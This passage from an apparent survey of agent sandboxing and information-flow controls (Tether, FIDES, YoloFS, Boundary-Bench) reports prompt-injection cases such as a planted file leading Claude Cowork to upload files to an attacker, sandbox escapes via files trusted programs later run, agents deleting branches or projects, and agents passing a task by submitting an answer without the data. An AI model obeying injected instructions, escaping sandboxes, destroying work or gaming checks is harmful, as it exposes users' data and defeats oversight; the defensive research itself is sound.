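| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Refuse | Not changed |

The first and last commands have identical text, so neither a text rule nor a fixed list of permitted files and hosts can distinguish them. Tether can, because it keeps a record of labels from one command to the next. If the agent first copies the inventory through several temporary files, each copy gets the label too.

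Tether also has a label for the agent's conversation. Write σ(r) for the label of file r, T for the label of the conversation, and ⊔ for the join. Leaving out some details about folders, the labels change as follows:

- When the agent reads r, T becomes T ⊔ σ(r).
- When the agent writes to r, σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T.
- When a command copies s to d, σ(d) becomes σ(s), and T stays the same.

The last rule keeps the conversation's label low when a program moves data that the model never reads. But system calls don't show what a program does with data in memory. If a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, even when the two are unrelated.

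### How well Tether worked

The researchers replayed recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. In the harmful sessions, the agent had a malicious side task as well as its main one.

| Benchmark | Harmful sessions blocked | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
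| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

Of the 74 false alarms, 50 involved edits to protected files that the main task hadn't asked for, such as changes to the list of user accounts during a software installation. Seven involved hosts that the task hadn't declared. Some users would want to be asked in such cases. The other 17 came from commands that read sensitive files, such as a search of the whole disk, which opens every file whether or not its contents matter.

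Real attacks are rare, so even at the combined false alarm rate of 4.7%, most of Tether's blocks in practice would be mistaken, as with the detector of disguised commands.

The perfect score on attacks applies only to sessions in which Tether could trace and model every action. It excludes background processes and databases, which Tether can block outright but many ordinary tasks need. It also excludes harm that depends on the meaning of a file's contents, such as malicious code in a file the agent is supposed to edit. According to the paper, 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest sessions and 22.1% of LinuxArena sessions involve this kind of harm, which no system of labels would catch.

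The researchers also refined the policy using sessions from the benchmarks, though they set each task's labels without looking at the side task. A new set of tasks would be a stronger test. They also told another agent to get past Tether in a small test environment. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed bugs. This test, too, discarded any command outside Tether's scope.

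For comparison, the researchers ran an open-source version of the model that reviews commands in Claude Code's auto mode. It blocked 91.6% of the harmful sessions and 9.7% of the harmless ones. With Tether's policy, it blocked 89.2% of the harmful sessions and 3.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore raised fewer false alarms than Tether but missed about one attack in nine. The choice of sessions favours Tether, but the model missed some attacks hidden inside scripts, which a monitor that observes the running command is more likely to catch.

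The prototype would need more engineering before deployment. It decrypts web traffic only for the benchmarks' simulated services, so real use would require a proxy that can read encrypted requests. Its method of tracing system calls is also slow.

### Labels inside the agent's program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, puts the labels on values in the agent's program instead of on files. According to Singh and Srinivasa, it separates planning from execution, so that untrusted data can't determine which steps the program takes. Each value carries what CaMeL calls capabilities, which record where the value came from and restrict where it may go. This makes them closer to Denning's labels than to Hardy's references. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

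*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the design to the "Dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, which keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, uses it too. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails, to be sent to a colleague:

1. The planning model calls the tool that fetches the emails. FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
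2. The planner asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents of the variable. The summary goes into another variable.
3. The planner sends the summary by name. FIDES permits this because the planner chose the action and the recipient without reading the emails.

A malicious email can still corrupt the summary, but it can't change the recipient. With its policies enabled, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo.

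Tracking values is more precise than watching system calls. If a program reads two files and uses only one, CaMeL can in principle give the result only that file's label. But this precision depends on knowing what each tool does with its arguments. *Tether* points out that an opaque shell command can move data between files without carrying the labels along.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much such commands matter. Their system, ActPlane, uses the Linux kernel to keep labels on processes, files and network connections. They compared it with a version of FIDES and two other checks on tool calls, using 190 recorded action sequences based on real projects' rules. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the other three detected 34% to 40%. The difference came mainly from violations inside scripts and other programs that the agent had started. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18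 of 76 compliant sequences. Many of the rules were about the order of events, such as testing before saving a change, so the result isn't specifically about secrets.

Data can also lose its label when an agent reads it as plain text. The agent runtime in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) checks labels when a tool passes on a reference to stored data, but if the agent has already read the data, a later request can contain the text without its label. A stricter setting lets the agent pass the reference to another tool but not read the data. This works as long as the agent can't get the same text some other way.

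### When almost everything is secret

A model combines everything in its conversation, and nobody can reliably tell which inputs affected a given sentence of its output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that a monitor must assume the output carries the labels of all the inputs. Labels therefore accumulate until they no longer distinguish protected data from other data, a problem known as over-tainting.

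Costa and colleagues also use labels that list who may read some data, and these make the effect easy to follow. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi may read one file, and Ben, Chi and Dev may read another. Only Ben and Chi may read a text based on both:

{Ana, Ben, Chi} ∩ {Ben, Chi, Dev} = {Ben, Chi}

If the agent then reads a file meant only for Ana and Dev, the intersection is empty, so the agent can't send its next message to anyone, even if it's only a greeting.

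Processes have the same problem. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* considers a system in which child processes inherit their parent's label. The research team wanted its compiler, but not its agent, to read certain source files. When the agent started the compiler, the compiler would inherit the agent's label, so the system would block it from reading the files and the build would fail.

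Hiding data in variables reduces over-tainting, because the planner's label rises only when the planner reads their contents. ActPlane lets an agent start a fresh process without the accumulated labels. Somebody usually still has to lower a label deliberately at some point, which is called declassification. For example, a company may want to publish a total calculated from confidential sales figures.

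FIDES can base this decision on how much information the isolated model's answer can carry. If the model may answer only yes or no, its answer carries at most one bit, and a policy may treat that as harmless. This is reasonable for a single question, but a long series of yes-or-no questions could extract a whole document. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists relaxing labels safely as an open problem.

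### Channels that carry no labelled data

Even perfect labels on files and messages would leave other ways to communicate. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could use somebody else's program on private data without the program passing the data to its owner. He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- Storage channels use something that the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file.
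- Legitimate channels carry information that the outsider is supposed to receive. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, which could also encode some of the customer's data.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information. A program might vary how heavily it uses the processor, and another program on the same machine could measure the effect.

For a coding agent, an upload to an approved host is a legitimate channel. Lampson's remedy, which he called masking, lets the customer determine what goes into the channel. The allowlist of four exact messages comes close to this because a trusted rule, not the agent, determined what the service could receive.

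Covert channels are much harder to close. Total isolation would prevent a program from using them, but Lampson considered it "quite impractical" because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. He suggested a less demanding alternative, limiting how much information a channel can carry. This protects large collections better than short secrets. At one bit per second, a 10-megabyte database would take about two and a half years to leak, while a 256-bit key would take about four minutes.

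A program can also reveal a secret by what it doesn't do. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Suppose a public variable starts at 1, and a program sets it to 0 only if a secret value is 0. If the variable is still 1 at the end, an observer learns that the secret isn't 0, although the program copied nothing. A monitor that updates labels only when a program writes a value will miss this leak.

An agent's choices can reveal information in the same way, for example if it visits one of two permitted web pages depending on what a secret file contains. FIDES doesn't prevent this, and its guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the length of network packets. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee that would cover the agent's choices and would in effect forbid any action with public effects after the agent had used a tool that might read a secret. A coding agent that had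 opened one confidential file could then no longer push code to a public repository.

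## Where is a boundary around objects too loose or too tight?

A sandbox's boundary is too loose if the agent can do serious harm with the files and hosts it is allowed to use, and too tight if the task needs something the agent is not allowed to use. One sandbox can have both faults. In 41 of the 290 misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox was poorly suited to the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or the graphics processor. Others let an agent delete project files or leak credentials that were available inside.

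### Harm inside the boundary

An agent that is allowed to edit a project can also ruin it. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm, 42% involved files outside the project, so banning agents from leaving the project folder would have made little difference to the other 58%. Agents replaced source code with placeholder text, emptied files, and discarded work that the user had not yet saved to the project's Git version history. The harm was at least partly permanent in 40% of the cases where the outcome is known.

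An agent can also cause harm through a file it is allowed to write. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) summarises escapes that the security company Pillar Security reproduced in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe.

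### When the operation matters more than the object

Suppose a company keeps its orders in a database table. An agent can read the table to answer a question without changing it, but deleting the table may stop the company from shipping anything. A rule that only controls whether the agent may use the table has to permit both actions or refuse both.

Shared branches in Git have the same problem. A branch is a line of successive versions. An ordinary push adds new versions to the end, while a forced push can replace versions already there, including a colleague's work. Both kinds of push can use the same host, credential and branch.

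These are realistic mistakes. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, and another that tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Such agents may well need access to the branches and the database for other work.

The operation alone doesn't determine the harm either. When Anthropic graded agents' actions by severity, it gave 0 out of 10 to overwriting a scratch file and 7 to deleting rows from a production database. Both actions destroy data, but nobody needs the scratch file. A useful rule therefore has to take into account both the operation and the object.

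This also applies to hosts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example from Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, and Anthropic's service had to be on the list of permitted hosts for Cowork to work.

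Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain gives an agent access to every function available there. It added a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so a request with somebody else's key now fails even though the host is still on the list.

### Rights for each operation

Lampson's access matrix already has room for such distinctions, since each entry lists what a program may do with an object. For an agent's processes, a more detailed row of the matrix might look like this, turned on its side:

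| Object | Read | Append | Change existing contents | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production table of orders | Yes | No | No | No |
| Activity log | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shared branch | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agent's own branch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Project files | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Such rules survive rewording only if the monitor identifies the operation, like the object, from the attempted access and not from the command's text.

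For a branch, the check is simple. Let h be the latest version on the branch, and h′ the version that would be the latest after the push. The push only adds to the branch if

h is an ancestor of h′

which means that tracing back the history of h′ eventually leads to h. A Git server can check this however the agent worded the command, and refuse any push that fails.

The check has to run where the operation is visible. The kernel can distinguish reading a file from deleting it because these are different system calls. When a program uses a remote database, the kernel handles only a network connection, so the database has to enforce the rights. Database systems commonly let an administrator give an account read-only access to a table. This works for an agent only if it has its own account or a mediator checks its requests.

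Tightening the boundary around an object can make it matter less which operations the agent runs on it. For example, the Git proxy in Claude Code on the web accepts pushes only to the session's working branch. If that branch holds only the agent's own work, rewriting it does little harm.

Claude Cowork offers three kinds of access to a folder: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The third still allows data loss, because a program that can overwrite a file can replace everything in it. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 44% of the harmful operations were writes and 39% were deletions, so banning only deletion would still allow the most common kind.

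An append-only rule would prevent overwriting, but programmers change lines in the middle of files all the time. Separate rights for each operation therefore suit logs, database tables and shared branches much better than source code.

### Text rules as warnings

Text rules are still useful for catching destructive mistakes among the actions a sandbox permits. According to Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the editor by default asks for approval before an agent runs risky commands such as `rm` and `del`, which delete files. The documentation calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

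Text rules suit that job because they work best against mistakes. If the agent words a command in a way that no rule matches, the user misses a warning, but the sandbox still protects everything outside the boundary. When a denylist is the only protection, the user can lose the files after the same miss.

A matching command can also prompt a check of the machine's state. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's auto mode gives its reviewing model the project's current status before running a command that could discard work not yet saved in Git. The command is harmless if there is nothing to discard, but matching its text against a pattern can't show whether there is.

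Auto mode also has default rules about remote branches. The programmer Willison quotes several under which the model must refuse forced pushes, the deletion of remote branches and direct pushes to a project's main branch. Commits should go to a new feature branch instead.

Every warning also takes up some of the user's attention, so a harness can't give many. Visual Studio Code reduces the number by letting its Copilot harness approve sandboxed commands before it checks the text rules, so the user gets no prompt even if a rule matches. This makes sense for most commands, but the user may get no warning before a command deletes project files, which the sandbox doesn't protect. Saving a copy of the files first would prevent the loss without a prompt.

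### Holding changes until the user accepts them

Zhong and colleagues apply that idea to every change an agent makes. Their Linux file system, YoloFS, sits between the agent's commands and the real files. It holds changes back until the user accepts them, records a snapshot after each command, and lets the user adjust permissions while the agent works.

The build with the malicious dependency shows how the parts fit together:

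1. The agent starts the build, and YoloFS doesn't ask the user to approve the command.
2. A script in the dependency tries to read the user's login key. YoloFS pauses the script and shows the user the path and the kind of access. The user refuses.
3. The script changes the settings of the user's shell. YoloFS saves the changed version separately and leaves the real file as it was. The agent's later commands work with the changed version.
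4. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the changed files and the refused access.
5. The agent recognises the attack, returns to the previous snapshot and tries a different dependency.
6. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent cannot do either.

YoloFS maintains a map from paths to contents. A path can lead to a new version in separate storage, to an original file, or to nothing if the agent has deleted the file. Renaming a file changes only the map, without copying the file. A journal records each change to the map, and replaying part of the journal restores an earlier state. Returning to a snapshot keeps the later changes, so the user can still inspect them.

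This adds little delay. In tests on a large file, reading and writing speeds stayed within 2% of the ordinary file system's. In a longer test on the Linux kernel's source code, the only extra time was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files.

Other ways of undoing an agent's work cover less. Anthropic says that Claude Code's rewind function doesn't track files changed by shell commands. Git doesn't cover files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, and the agent may be able to delete the folder where Git stores its history.

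Holding changes back also helps protect the files that trusted programs later use. A program running outside YoloFS works with the real files, so it can't load the agent's version until the user commits it. After the commit, protection depends on whether the user noticed anything wrong in the review.

Each path in YoloFS has one of five policies:

| Policy | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Permitted | Permitted |
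| Write-ask | Permitted | Asks the user |
| Read-only | Permitted | Refused |
| Ask | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Deny | Refused | Refused |

In YoloFS, a folder's policy applies to everything below it unless a more specific path has its own. When YoloFS prompts the user about an access, the user can decide for that access only or create a rule for later ones. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies the access. The policies don't distinguish appending from overwriting or deleting, but that matters less when the user can still discard the change.

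### Did agents notice the damage?

To find out whether agents would use the snapshots, Zhong and colleagues prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, and they did not tell the agents to look for it. For instance, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. In three projects the agent could read the whole script, in five the damage was hidden behind one or more further scripts, and in three it was inside a compiled program.

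With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11 tasks. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source folder to a new place and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. YoloFS still held the accepted changes for the user to reject.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Codex asked in all 11 because its sandbox blocked the commands. But it asked whether to run the command outside the sandbox, without mentioning the files that the command would delete.

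The result is encouraging, but the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. A missing file is much easier to spot in a list of three changes than in a list of hundreds. The commands also weren't written to hide their effects from someone reading the list. In the three remaining tasks, the outcome depends on the user's review, which the experiment didn't test. Users do reject far more of Claude's plans than of its permission prompts, so they may pay more attention to one review at the end than to dozens of interruptions.

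A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex CLI | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS halved the interruptions in Claude Code without reducing the success rate. Codex did equally well on both measures with an ordinary sandbox, so the advantage of YoloFS over Codex is in undoing changes. The interruption count leaves out the final review. The test software approved every request and chose "don't ask again" wherever it could, so the results don't show whether people would make good decisions about individual paths.

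### Why undoing can't recall a secret

YoloFS can restore files only. Write the state of the world as (f, e), where f stands for the files and e for everything else, including what other people know. A command changes both:

(f, e) → (f′, e′)

Returning to the snapshot gives (f, e′). If the command sent a login key to an attacker, the attacker's copy is part of e′, so restoring the files doesn't remove it. The user has to replace the key and hope nobody has used it yet. Replacing the key doesn't help with data already stolen, and leaked customer records can't be replaced.

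Leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations in the reports, and they are easy to miss. In 8% of the cases where the user's awareness is known, the user never realised that anything had happened, and these cases typically involved stolen credentials.

This is why YoloFS asks before an access it can't undo. The user's answer may still be wrong, particularly if an attacker has deceived them. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a harmless-looking prompt that included a request to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have helped, because the instruction came from the user.

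Many other effects are outside the file system too. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that restoring a project's files doesn't reverse network requests, deployments or changes to external services. A backup might restore rows deleted from a production database, but not the orders the company lost in the meantime.

### What a strict boundary costs

Refusing more in advance avoids some of these harms but makes work harder. Boundary-Bench, the August 2026 benchmark presented in *Permission Denied*, measures how much harder. It runs 12 agents, each a model paired with a harness, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a collection of demanding command-line jobs. Each agent tries each task three times at each of three policy levels:

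- The open level gives the agent administrator rights, an unrestricted network and a writable file system.
- The middle level removes administrator rights and leaves files and the network open.
- The strictest level permits connections to a list of 205 domains, makes most of the file system read-only and removes further privileges.

The operating system and a proxy enforce the restrictions, and the agents aren't told about them. An agent finds out about a limit when a command fails with an ordinary error.

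Under the strictest level, all 12 agents completed fewer tasks at higher cost. Success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and cost rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The table includes the agents at both ends of each range.

| Model | Success, open | Success, middle | Success, strictest | Cost increase, open to strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29.2% |
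| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21.4% |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least and its cost rose by far the most, while GPT-5.6 Luna showed nearly the reverse. With three attempts per task, small differences between agents may be due to chance.

The policy made seven tasks impossible by design. Six required the agent to write to system folders that the policy made read-only, such as by installing a program at a specified location. The seventh needed a file from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, which wasn't on the list of allowed domains. Agents still passed it 13 times by submitting the correct number without obtaining the data, because the checker looked only for the number.

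The researchers established that the other 82 tasks were still possible. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 of them, and for the other 32 they wrote a new one that obeyed the policy. The agents still lost between 2.4 and 13.5 points on these 82 tasks, so impossible tasks explain only part of the loss.

Most of the remaining loss came from the 32 tasks that needed a new solution. Success on them fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, compared with a drop from 73.8% to 71.8% on the other 50. This suggests that an organisation planning a sandbox can test it easily by first running some known solutions inside it. Agents will probably struggle with the tasks where those solutions fail.

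On the 82 possible tasks, timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% of runs and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%, while the share that stopped early barely changed. To see where the extra money went, the researchers read 200 runs by one agent on two tasks under the strictest level. The typical cost had roughly tripled on both tasks, almost always because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling its tools from source. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

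### Why the restrictions can't be separated

The 12 agents' average success rate was about 74% at the open level, 61% without administrator rights and 59% at the strictest level. Losing administrator rights appears to have lowered success by about 12 points, and limits on files and hosts by only two more.

For a developer whose agent already runs as an ordinary user, two points is a reasonable estimate of the further loss on these tasks. It doesn't isolate the effect of the limits on files and hosts, because the strictest level adds both together with tighter limits on privileges, and no runs tested only one of them.

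The restrictions also overlap. Installing software the usual way requires administrator rights, a writable system folder and often a download, so it fails if any of these is missing. If the agent has already failed the task without administrator rights, blocking the download can't lower the score further. If the researchers had restricted the network first, the same block might have appeared to lower the score much more.

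This overlap was common. Of the 32 tasks whose original solution stopped working, 26 ran into the limits on files and privileges together, and 11 of those also ran into the network limits. Only six were affected by a single kind of restriction, the network limits. Separating three restrictions would take tests of at least

2³ = 8

combinations, and Boundary-Bench has three levels.

The tasks also differ from everyday programming. Terminal-Bench lets agents do as they like in disposable containers, and many of its solutions rely on that freedom. The restrictions should hinder an agent less when it fixes bugs in a project whose software is already installed. But the strictest level leaves all files readable, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much hiding files would hinder an agent. It also doesn't measure how much harm the restrictions prevent.

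### Fewer prompts, if the sandbox stays on

Anthropic reports a much better result from adding a sandbox to Claude Code, with 84% fewer permission prompts. The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Boundary-Bench compares a restricted agent with one that may do anything, while Anthropic compares a sandbox with a harness that asked for approval before writing files, running commands or using the network. A sandbox can therefore limit an agent more than having no restrictions would, yet still interrupt the user less than constant approval requests.

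The 84% figure measures prompts to users, so it doesn't show how many tasks the sandbox blocked or how many harmful actions it stopped. But fewer prompts may also improve safety if users give more attention to the ones that remain.

That benefit disappears if users turn the sandbox off. Zhong and colleagues warn that repeated requests to rerun blocked commands outside the sandbox push users towards disabling it entirely. In one of their reports, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

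It is unknown how many people disable their sandboxes. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, but that mode is separate from the sandbox, so the figure is evidence only of how users respond to interruptions.

A simple calculation shows why this matters when choosing how strict to be. Let q be the share of harmful actions that a sandbox stops while it is on, and d the share of harmful actions that occur while it is off. The sandbox then stops

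q(1 − d)

of all harmful actions. With invented numbers, a strict sandbox with q = 0.95 and d = 0.40 stops 57%, while a looser one with q = 0.80 and d = 0.05 stops 76%.

A boundary that an administrator makes compulsory still has to let people work. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, with no component that could grant an exception. Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic then moved the program that runs the agent outside the virtual machine, so that Claude could still respond and help with the fault, but kept code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers outside, partly because some needed to communicate with other programs on the user's computer.

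Smaller exceptions can also make a strict boundary tolerable. When Codex reruns a blocked command outside its sandbox, the command can access everything the user can, even if it needed only one more folder. YoloFS instead prompts the user about the specific path the command tried to reach, so a hasty approval exposes only that path.
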